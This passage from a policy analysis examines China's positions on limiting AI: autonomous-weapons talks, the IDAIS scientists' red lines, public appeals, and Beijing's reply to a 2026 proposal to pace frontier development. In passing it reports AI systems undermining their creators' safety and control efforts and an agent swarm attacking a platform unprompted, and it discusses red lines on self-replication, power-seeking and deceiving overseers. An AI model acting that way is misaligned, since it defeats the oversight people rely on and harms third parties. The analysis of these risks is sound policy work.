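China's defenders can reply that other military powers have offered less. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments in November 2026, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). TIME noted that several countries at the talks could accuse Washington of the same double game as Beijing. Reports conflict on France and Germany. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, whereas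 Antena 3 says the two opposed a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement.

China accepts that a treaty should prohibit some autonomous weapons. This position is more useful than a flat refusal because negotiators can try to widen the category of banned weapons, and it is harder for Beijing to object to the principle of a ban after proposing one. It also counts against the view that China alone is holding back the talks.

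The critics are still right that China's definition makes its proposed ban narrow, and US resistance to binding rules doesn't change that. The proposal would not require the Chinese military to give up any weapon it is known to want. China has also not offered to accept a wider ban if the United States did the same. Such an offer would be much better evidence that China is willing to accept limits on condition that others do.

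China could make such an offer during the two years of talks that follow the Geneva conference. It could agree to drop "evolution" and "indiscriminate killing" from the list, so that the ban would cover any lethal weapon that operates without human control and that nobody can stop. It could go further and accept the Red Cross's proposal on weapons that target people, which would rule out some drones even if their operators could recall them. Either change would limit how Chinese forces could use autonomous swarms, so Beijing would have good reason to insist that American forces accept the same rule.

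## Red lines endorsed by Chinese scientists

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have endorsed much stricter limits on AI than their government has proposed. They have done so mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft and sign joint statements. Four people convened the first meeting: Andrew Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

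In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957. He credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral observer. But his comparison sets a useful standard, because the Pugwash scientists mattered only to the extent that governments adopted their ideas.

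### Five statements and their Chinese signatories

The table lists the signatories from mainland China. The names come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, from Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Statement | Returning signatories | New signatories and their posts |
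|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire, October 2023 | – | Andrew Yao (Tsinghua; dean, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute); Zhang Ya-Qin (dean, Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research); Zeng Yi (Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences); Zhang Hongjiang (founding chairman, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) |
| Beijing, March 2024 | All four | Fu Ying (former vice foreign minister); Xue Lan (dean, Schwarzman College, Tsinghua); Huang Tiejun (chairman) and Wang Zhongyuan (director) of the Beijing Academy; Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Zhang Peng (chief executive, Zhipu AI); Li Hang (head of research, ByteDance); Tian Tian (chief executive, RealAI); Edward Tian (chairman, China Broadband Capital) |
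| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Fu Ying, Xue, Wang, Yang Yaodong | Tang Jie (chief scientist, Zhipu AI); He Tianxing (Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute); Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying, Xue, Tian Tian, He, Lu | Wei Kai (director) and Hu Naying of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology; Zhu Yibo (co-founder, StepFun); Xu Wei (Tsinghua); Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong (Fudan University); Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory); Brian Tse (chief executive, Concordia AI) |
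| London, April 2026 | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the two whom Tsinghua named | – |

Zhang Ya-Qin also attended the Venice meeting, but published lists disagree on whether he signed there.

The scientists first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). By coincidence, Xi Jinping announced his Global AI Governance Initiative on the day the meeting began. In a statement published just before the Bletchley summit, the scientists warned that advanced AI would pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They asked governments to create an international regulator, make developers register their most advanced systems and have them audited, and require procedures for shutting a system down immediately. They also wanted developers to spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. Several of the Chinese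 signatories attended the summit.

The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed a few days later, included none of these measures. The two texts also described the problem differently. According to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the scientists wanted to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development". So they were already worried about how companies build AI as well as how people use it.

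### The Beijing red lines

Five months later the scientists met in Beijing and listed five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents these red lines as limits on AI development, and its signatories said they would add to the list at later meetings. About half of the two dozen signatories were from mainland China.

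The line on replication and improvement would slow frontier work the most. It rules out any system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and it also covers a system that builds others at least as capable as itself. A developer could probably prevent unauthorised copying by denying a model access to its own files and to outside servers. But the developer would also have to keep people involved whenever AI worked on its own successor. AI companies hope to move faster by automating their research, and this line would limit how much of it they could automate.

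How much a human approval requirement would slow AI self-improvement depends on what counts as approval. Suppose an AI system can improve itself once a day, and a human team needs four days for a review. Twenty improvements would take 20 days with no review, 100 days if people had to approve each one before the next began, and 24 days if people reviewed the whole batch at the end. Both procedures involve explicit human approval, and the signatories did not choose between them.

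Under the red line on power-seeking, no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A developer would therefore have to stop its systems from, for example, acquiring money, computing power or access rights that their tasks did not require. The developer could still build more capable models, because the red line restricts conduct rather than ability, but it would need to supervise them more closely. The word "unduly" is open to interpretation. An AI assistant that rents a server to finish a job has gained some power, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that was too much.

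The red line on weapons of mass destruction mainly concerns misuse. It says that no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design such weapons, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A developer could comply by removing dangerous material from the training data, blocking certain requests or restricting who can use the model, while continuing to improve it in other fields. Compliance would be harder for companies that publish their models for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards. Many Chinese developers publish their models this way, and the government encourages it.

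The line on cyberattacks restricts AI capabilities, although it also sounds like a ban on misuse. Under its wording, no system should be "able to autonomously execute" attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Finding and exploiting a software flaw takes much the same skills as repairing it, so a developer that wanted to remove the ability to attack might have to accept a model that is worse at programming and give up one of the most profitable uses of AI. Taken literally, this line would therefore slow frontier work too. A ban only on carrying out the attacks would restrict developers much less.

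The red line on deception supports the other four by ruling out any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of them. It would allow a model that bluffs at poker. But if a developer could not tell whether a model was hiding dangerous abilities during tests, it would have to find better tests or stop work on that model.

The burden of proof may matter more than any individual red line. The signatories wanted developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. Under most product rules, a regulator needs evidence of danger before it can stop a company, but under this proposal a lack of evidence of safety would be enough. If nobody knew how to give such assurance for a new frontier model, its developer would have to wait until safety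 research found a way.

To enforce the red lines, the signatories also proposed that governments immediately require developers to register models and training runs above certain levels of compute or capability, and that countries have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a shared standard. The audit is the proposal most relevant to mutual restraint because it would reward countries that accepted the limits and penalise those that did not. China's government has not proposed anything like the audit in its AI governance plans.

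In Beijing, the scientists raised their target for safety spending from 30% to a third of research and development budgets, and asked government funders to meet it too. If a company now spends 5% of a fixed budget on safety, reaching a third would cut its other spending by about 30%. That might slow its progress considerably, unless it raised its total budget.

### What Venice added

The Beijing statement did not specify whom a developer would have to convince. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which the scientists issued in Venice in September 2024, proposes that it should be the authorities in the developer's own country. The procedure would work roughly as follows.

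1. Experts and governments set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to crossing a red line.
2. Models below the thresholds need only limited testing.
3. The developer of a model above them submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the design has a low probability of causing harm. Engineers in other dangerous industries already do this.
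4. Independent auditors get enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims.
5. The government may require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to further training or deployment".
6. After release, the developer and the authorities keep monitoring the model, and automatic checks can shut it down if someone uses it outside the conditions that the safety case covered.

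The fifth step comes closest to a mechanism for slowing development. It would let a government halt the training of a model that had become too capable for its developer to vouch for. The signatories presented this as an option, writing that states "could" require it.

Beijing might favour the reliance on domestic authorities, because Chinese developers would answer to a Chinese regulator. But Beijing and Washington would have to trust each other's regulators. To address this, the scientists proposed that countries make their frameworks similar enough to recognise each other's results, and that a new international body bring the national authorities together. The body would ensure that each state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and "tripwires" to signal danger. It could eventually also set standards for verifying that states had adopted them.

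The scientists also wanted independent funds for verification research, so that states could eventually check each other's safety claims and declarations of large training runs. They argued that trusted verification had let rival governments make agreements before and could do so again. In the trust dilemma described earlier, verification makes each side more confident that the other is holding back. The Chinese signatories therefore supported verification, which a reciprocal deal would need and which Chinese officials had not offered at the AI summits or in the talks on autonomous weapons.

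Ten months after the Venice statement, the Chinese government's Action Plan also proposed mutual recognition of safety tests. Some of the statement's signatories advise the government and may have contributed the idea, but mutual recognition is also common in trade agreements, so it is impossible to be sure. The plan left out the power to halt training, which would have allowed shared test results to limit development.

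### From Shanghai to London

When the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, they believed that one of the dangers they had described in Beijing had begun to appear. They wrote that some AI systems had already shown "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This is close to the deception the Beijing signatories wanted to rule out, although their red line applied only to systems that consistently misled people.

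According to IDAIS's summary of the Shanghai statement, the signatories wanted governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring from developers, and wanted more work on systems that are safe by design. They also asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. These lines would cover actions that AI must never take, whereas three of the five Beijing lines ruled out systems with certain abilities. Governments would probably find a list of forbidden actions easier to accept, but it would do less to slow development, because developers could keep building powerful systems as long as those systems didn't take the forbidden actions.

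In London in April 2026, the scientists focused on people who might use AI to attack others. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in English and Chinese. The signatories warned that groups or individuals with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that some damage was now likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. Loss of control over AI systems, their main concern in earlier statements, appears only near the end, as one of the longer-term risks.

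| Subject | Beijing, 2024 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No system able to carry out serious attacks by itself | Testing and delayed release above agreed thresholds; early access for trusted defenders; identity checks on users |
| Biological weapons | No system that substantially helps anyone design them | Filtered training data; the riskiest tools and data only for vetted users; compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material |
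| Stage at which the limits apply | Development and use | Mostly release and access |
| Means of enforcement | Registration, and audits tied to market access | A "legal compact" on testing and delay, not just voluntary promises |
| United States and China | Not singled out | "Particular responsibility" for coordination |

The London signatories wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. If so, some developers had come close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, and may have crossed it. The scientists proposed controlling who could use these systems and when, but did not ask for them to be dismantled. Their proposal was a practical response to an urgent problem, but it also suggests that a red line does little to restrain developers when no government has agreed to enforce it.

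A delayed release isn't a slowdown in the sense used here, because a company can keep training its next model while it waits. The signatories considered delays especially important for openly published models, which nobody can recall. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin therefore endorsed a restriction on open publication, which their own government promotes. It would affect Chinese companies more than American ones that keep their best models private, so the two scientists' signatures are better evidence of sincere concern than support for a limit that would mainly affect foreigners.

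Governments might accept the London approach more easily than the Beijing red lines because it requires little trust between the United States and China. Both would benefit from keeping advanced hacking tools away from terrorists and criminals, and neither would have to give up its own tools. The Chinese text defines non-state actors as those acting without government authorisation, so the proposals are not aimed at hackers who work for a state.

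### Two public appeals

The IDAIS statements came out of small meetings. In the autumn of 2025, some of the same Chinese scientists also signed two appeals that were open to the public.

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York in September 2025. Its signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They set no other conditions and did not say that one country should wait for another. On the campaign's website, the organisers give examples of red lines, including a ban on AI systems that replicate without human permission, but add that the campaign does not endorse any specific line. A Chinese scientist could therefore sign without accepting the five Beijing lines. By late November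 2026, China and the United States had made no agreement that met the Call's description.

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are among the most prominent signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its list of individual signatories also includes Tang Jie, Huang Tiejun, Brian Tse, and Liang Zheng and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua. Four Chinese organisations signed in their own names: Zhipu AI, under its international name, Z.ai; the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, where Zeng is dean; and the Shanghai AI Research Institute.

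The Future of Life Institute published the other appeal on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. According to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept controllable, and the public strongly supports building it.

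Such a prohibition would ban a capability, the fourth of the five steps described at the start. It could slow frontier work well before anyone built a superintelligence, because nobody knows which further improvements would produce one. A cautious regulator would stop developers early, even if an ambitious company insisted it was still far from superintelligence. The appeal does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus. It is also unclear how anyone would measure public support in China, where the Communist Party controls political debate. Neither condition depends on what a rival country does, so the appeal is not a conditional offer.

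Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the appeal, as The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported, and so did Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI. In February 2026 Zeng discussed it with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), under a headline that continued "Better slow than sorry". State media would hardly have used those words if the authorities considered the idea of slowing down unacceptable. But an interview with a scientist does not commit the government, and China Daily placed it in the opinion section.

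Zeng has been at least as direct with foreign audiences. According to MIRI, he said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical way to do it. Xue, on the same panel, was more diplomatic, describing existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI as fragmented and less effective than they should be.

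### Which companies signed

Zhipu AI is the only major Chinese developer whose leaders have repeatedly signed these statements. Zhang Peng, its chief executive, endorsed the Beijing red lines and the prohibition on superintelligence, and Tang Jie, its founder and chief scientist, signed the Venice statement. Tang and the company joined the Global Call. The company had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, where the Carnegie Endowment described most Chinese companies as "conspicuously absent" from the signatories.

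These signatures don't seem to have slowed the company down. On 30 September 2025, three weeks before the superintelligence statement, Zhipu AI released a new model, GLM-4.6. The same day, according to Business Day (2025), Zhang said that superintelligence was too vague a concept to tie to a specific date. He thought it might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects. Someone with these views could still want a ban, but a company gives up little by supporting a prohibition on something its chief executive considers distant or poorly defined.

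Senior people from three other technology companies are on the IDAIS lists. Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner ByteDance, signed in Beijing but not in Venice or Shanghai. Tian Tian of the AI security company RealAI signed in Beijing and Shanghai, and Zhu Yibo of the model developer StepFun signed in Shanghai. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, met the scientists in Beijing but is not among the signatories.

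Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's most important AI developers, signed the statements from Beijing, Venice or Shanghai. Neither company is among the organisations that joined the Global Call. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight leading AI companies and finds no signatories to that statement at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. A Chinese agreement based on these statements would therefore require the government to bind companies that have not publicly supported them.

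American companies did not do much better. Six employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed the superintelligence statement, but none of these companies' leaders had, and nobody from Meta or xAI had signed. Zhang was the only chief executive among the eight. The lack of support from company leaders is a reason to doubt that developers in either country would slow down voluntarily, but it does not show that Chinese companies are unusually opposed.

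### How far the scientists speak for the state

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, reports that the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The scientists met senior officials again after the Shanghai dialogue. The organisers did not name the officials or their ministries, so it is unclear whether the officials had any authority over AI policy. Their enthusiasm may also have been politeness, or may have been more for cooperation in general than for the limits themselves.

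The signatories' official ties are stronger evidence. Fu Ying was a vice foreign minister, Xue Lan advises the State Council, and both have helped lead CnAISDA. Wei Kai and Hu Naying work for a think tank under the industry ministry that helps prepare its rules. They would have taken a professional risk by signing something the ministry strongly opposed. The government could also have prevented the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. It evidently considers proposals to restrict AI development a legitimate subject for well-connected experts to discuss.

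No Chinese ministry signed any of the statements or appeals, and no signatory is listed as a serving Chinese minister or ministry official. The format allowed officials to sign. Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's media and communications authority, signed in Venice, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs Singapore's AI safety institute, signed in both Beijing and Venice. A Chinese official could have done the same if the government had wanted to show support without making a formal commitment.

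Organisers of the Global Call see more official support than this, and include Premier Li Qiang among the political leaders who have backed binding international guardrails on AI. Li did propose the World AI Cooperation Organization, but the Chinese government has not claimed that the organization can bind developers. The organisers' list of governments and international bodies that sent representatives to their workshops in the months after the launch includes Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore and Japan, but not China.

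China's official texts are the best evidence of what the government took from the scientists. The government released its Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day after the scientists' dialogue there ended. The drafters had probably finished before the scientists signed their latest statement, but they had sixteen months to consider the Beijing red lines and ten to consider the Venice proposals. The plan contains no red lines, no requirement that developers prove safety before continuing, and no international audit.

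## Beijing's answer to the slowdown proposal of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, proposed slowing the development of frontier AI. Chinese officials' public replies were less definite than the rejection that several news outlets reported, and Amodei had offered China very little. A rejection would matter because slowing development is the fifth and most demanding of the steps described at the start, and China had never been asked to agree to it in a summit text.

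### What Amodei proposed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, rather than halt training, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

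He linked the idea of "pacing the frontier" to a July 2026 letter of that name, in which employees of AI companies had appealed to governments about the pace of development. His own plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. The plan included China only in the third step, in which democratic governments would "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible".

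TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei raised the idea of a global pause but called an agreement on one "unlikely". In the meantime, he wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he urged policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on chip smuggling, and to prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad.

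He thought the American lead over China also limited how far the United States could slow down. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, a South Korean analysis, explains his argument that projects linked to the Communist Party would overtake the United States if it slowed by more than that lead.

The lead matters so much to this plan because it determines how much extra time American companies gain for safety work before China draws level. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The gap closes by half a month every month, so China draws level after 24 months. The Americans have by then made 12 months of progress, which gives them 12 extra months for safety work. The result is the same at any reduced speed. With a lead of *L* months and a pace of *f* (a fraction of full speed), China draws level after *L*/(1 −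 *f*) months, American companies have by then made *fL*/(1 − *f*) months of progress, and the difference is *L*.

A country that slows down alone can therefore gain no more time than the length of its lead. To get the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, the United States would need to be a year or two ahead. An Anthropic paper on AI leadership in 2028 argues for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Export controls would help create that lead, and the slowdown would use it up. An agreement with China would remove the limit, because if both countries slowed in proportion, neither would catch up with the other however long they kept to the agreement.

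### Guo Jiakun's two answers

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the official reply at a press conference on 14 September. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, citing Bloomberg, reported it as a refusal in *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ* ("China rejected American developers' calls to slow down AI development", 2026).

Guo's words don't support this. According to OhmyNews, a Reuters reporter had asked about both the proposal to slow down and the claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States. Guo replied that AI development concerned the common welfare of humanity, and that all sides should work to make it open, inclusive and beneficial to everyone. He added that spreading various "threat narratives", seeking confrontation and competing viciously would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He did not mention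 the speed of development.

Some of the confusion comes from translation. *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Korea Times, reports that Guo condemned "fearmongering", which in English sounds like a dismissal of fears about AI. The Chinese phrase, "threat narratives", fits at least as well with Beijing's decades-old complaint about people who call China a threat.

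Chinese media differed on what Guo was responding to. The state newspaper Legal Daily, in *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), presented his answer as a response to American companies that had called China's AI a threat to the United States. Xinhua presented the same answer as a response to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had called for companies to slow down. Its headline, however, referred to "AI threat narratives". Guo may have been responding to both.

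Bloomberg asked Guo the next day to explain China's view of the slowdown and its assessment of the risk of someone using AI to make biological weapons. Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) reports that he had taken note of the American executives' remarks. According to OhmyNews's summary of the rest, he said that no single country or company could produce an effective solution and that the problem needed genuine multilateralism. This answer is more informative than his first because Guo accepted that there was a problem to solve and objected to a few Americans solving it for everyone.

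OhmyNews concludes that China objected to an American company writing the speed limit, not to the limit itself. The first part is well supported, but the claim that China had no objection to a limit goes too far. Guo neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown, and he twice had the chance to say that China would accept a limit from another source and did not.

### The newspapers and the other ministries

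State newspapers were much harsher. In an editorial on 13 September, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China". It published another critical commentary two days later. China Daily called Amodei's suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The charge of self-interest was plausible, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the plan contradictory in a Global Times report reprinted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). His criticism is understandable, because Amodei wanted Beijing's cooperation while also wanting to keep its companies short of chips.

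None of this commits the government, though foreign commentators sometimes took it as official policy. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto wrongly attributed the newspaper's phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, the one person able to rule out a slowdown.

It is doubtful that the Commerce Ministry replied to Amodei at all. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry had commented on his essay, but other accounts connect its remarks to a different dispute. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. OhmyNews dates the ministry's response to 9 September, three days before the essay. The ministry called the accusation groundless, described distillation as a neutral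 technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to put pressure on Chinese firms. It also said it was ready for constructive talks on AI based on equality and mutual benefit. This offer to talk was the second step, and it did not concern the pace of development.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI that same weekend. The Associated Press reported that a top security official, whom it did not name, had accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The first version of the AP report dated the essay to Saturday, the day Amodei published his. The later version, carried by KPBS as *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), dated it to Sunday. Either way, Chen almost certainly wrote his essay before he could have read Amodei's.

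His essay is still a useful guide to the security ministry's worries. The Vesti.bg report *Китай отговори: Плашенето с AI не помага на никого*, from Bulgaria, says Chen warned that unchecked misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. The first two are dangers to Communist Party rule, and Beijing can address them through its own controls on Chinese companies and users. Amodei's main fear was that developers could lose control of their systems, and one country's rules cannot contain that danger if another country's companies cause it.

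Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. On 14 September, the day of Guo's first answer, the Cyberspace Administration released an updated AI safety framework that warned of larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks, and the timing supports her view that Beijing takes the risk seriously.

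### Why the exchange tested so little

Nobody with the power to slow American AI had asked China to slow down. Amodei could make promises only for his own company. President Trump had dismissed the calls for a slowdown, so Beijing had no government to make a deal with. Altman and Musk had publicly supported pacing, but OhmyNews points out that neither had endorsed the measures against China. There was also no draft for Chinese officials to accept or refuse that set a rate of progress, a starting date or a way to inspect Chinese laboratories.

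The terms Amodei did describe would have kept China behind. In the trust dilemma described earlier, joint restraint was worth 4 to each player, and racing against a restrained rival was worth 3. Suppose joint restraint on Amodei's terms is worth only 2.5 to China, because China would stay in second place. China would then face a prisoner's dilemma, and would race even if it could verify American restraint perfectly.

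With these payoffs, a China that turned down Amodei's proposal would still accept restraint on equal terms, worth 4, if it trusted the United States to keep to them. A China that wanted no limits on any terms would also have turned him down, so the refusal does not show whether Beijing was willing to restrain itself conditionally.

### The offer that Beijing did not make

Guo could have given a more revealing answer by saying that China would slow down if the United States did the same and lifted its chip controls. Beijing has long made a similar proposal on nuclear weapons, urging the other nuclear powers to join it in a mutual promise not to use them first. An offer on AI would have carried little risk in September 2026, because Trump was very unlikely to accept it, and it would have made Washington look like the obstacle. That low risk would also have made the offer weak evidence of sincerity.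 Even so, if Beijing wanted a reciprocal slowdown, it passed up a good opportunity to ask for one.

Guo's caution at the press conference has innocent explanations. Spokesmen repeat agreed positions rather than announce new ones, and the top leadership, and probably the planning agency, would have had to approve an offer of this size. Xi was also due to meet Trump on 24 September, so officials had reason to keep any proposal for private talks. These explanations would be less convincing if the silence continued over the following months.

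China also had a commercial reason not to raise the subject, since its AI companies were winning customers quickly. In the week to 6 September, Chinese models handled 56.72 trillion of the 115 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models. OhmyNews reports that they had been ahead of American models there for 19 weeks in a row. On 10 September DeepSeek released another model and cut its prices again. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, however, and a company can sell a cheap, popular model without advancing the state of the art. Vedomosti, again citing Bloomberg, reported that the authorities regard AI as important to growth and to the contest with Washington, and show no willingness to slow it voluntarily.

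Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change how Beijing manages the open release of models. But based on Beijing's behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, she expects it would close itself off and not share what had happened. If she is right, such an incident could lead China to restrain its own companies without making it any more willing to join a mutual arrangement, which would depend on each side telling the other about its accidents.

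### The dispute over export controls

Amodei believes the controls make restraint possible. In a February 2025 interview with Schneider for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that neither country would hold back if the two were level. This makes some sense, because a small burst of speed can decide a close race, while a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and check for danger. The model by Roussel and colleagues described earlier supports the same conclusion. Anthropic also says that a larger American lead would help talks with China on safety.

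But this reasoning explains only why the leader might slow down, not why the country behind would. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published on 6 October by the legal affairs site Lawfare, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade in order to secure a mutual deal. Amodei would keep the controls whatever China did, so China could gain no relief by cooperating. Salib's threat, by contrast, can work only if Washington does not carry it out once China agrees.

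Neither country can be sure how strong its position would be in such a bargain. NDTV reports that Trump had been open to selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and that Beijing had avoided buying it in order to develop its own chip industry. Permission to buy similar chips would therefore be a poor reward for slowing down. Beijing might value access to the best chips, or to the machines that make them, much more, but Amodei most wants to prevent those exports. China could also answer new restrictions by limiting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that the American AI boom relied on many data-centre components from China.

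If the American agencies are right that Chinese companies improve their models by distilling American ones, an American slowdown would leave those companies with less to learn from. China would catch up more slowly than in the calculation above, so the United States could slow down for longer than its lead alone would suggest. This effect would weaken if Washington got better at stopping distillation.

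By November the American government had adopted one of the measures that Amodei wanted against China, new rules on rented data centres abroad, but not a slowdown. The American restraints were voluntary. In September six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord as similar to his first step and proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also restated his third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official who had suspected in September that the export controls would come before the restraint had more evidence for that suspicion by November.

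### Liu Chong's graded responses

The most concrete Chinese contribution came from Liu Chong, a scholar at a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, rather than from the government's public replies. In late September 2026 he proposed that countries define several levels of AI risk, each with a matching response, instead of relying on a fixed red line. He also wanted them to agree on terms for when developers should slow or halt training. This directly addresses the fifth step, which Guo had avoided.

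The table illustrates how such a scheme could work for cyberattacks. The levels and responses are invented for the example and are not Liu's.

| Level | What tests show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model helps a skilled attacker work faster | Training continues, and the developer reports the result |
| 2 | The model carries out most of a serious attack with some human help | Training slows, with a review before each large increase in compute |
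| 3 | The model carries out a serious attack by itself | Training halts until the developer can show that it has controlled the danger |

The red line on cyberattacks that scientists endorsed in Beijing in 2024 corresponds roughly to the third level. With only a red line, a developer could train at full speed until its model crossed it, and might not find out until afterwards. A graded scheme would slow the developer earlier, when a mistake would matter less. But governments would have to agree on every boundary between levels, and a government that wanted to protect its companies could keep insisting that a model was still at the lower level.

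Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the other Chinese signatories of the 2024 Venice statement had already endorsed parts of this idea, but their plan left each country's own authorities to apply the thresholds. Liu's proposal for shared terms is closer to what a reciprocal slowdown would require, because Washington and Beijing would each know in advance what would oblige the other to slow down.

His affiliation makes the proposal more significant than a similar one from a university. China's security services would probably have a say in any agreement that let foreigners examine Chinese AI, and a scholar at a think tank tied to their ministry is unlikely to discuss halting training if the ministry considers the subject forbidden. The proposal is still far from a government offer, and the minister, Chen Yixin, had written about misuse and foreign obstruction.

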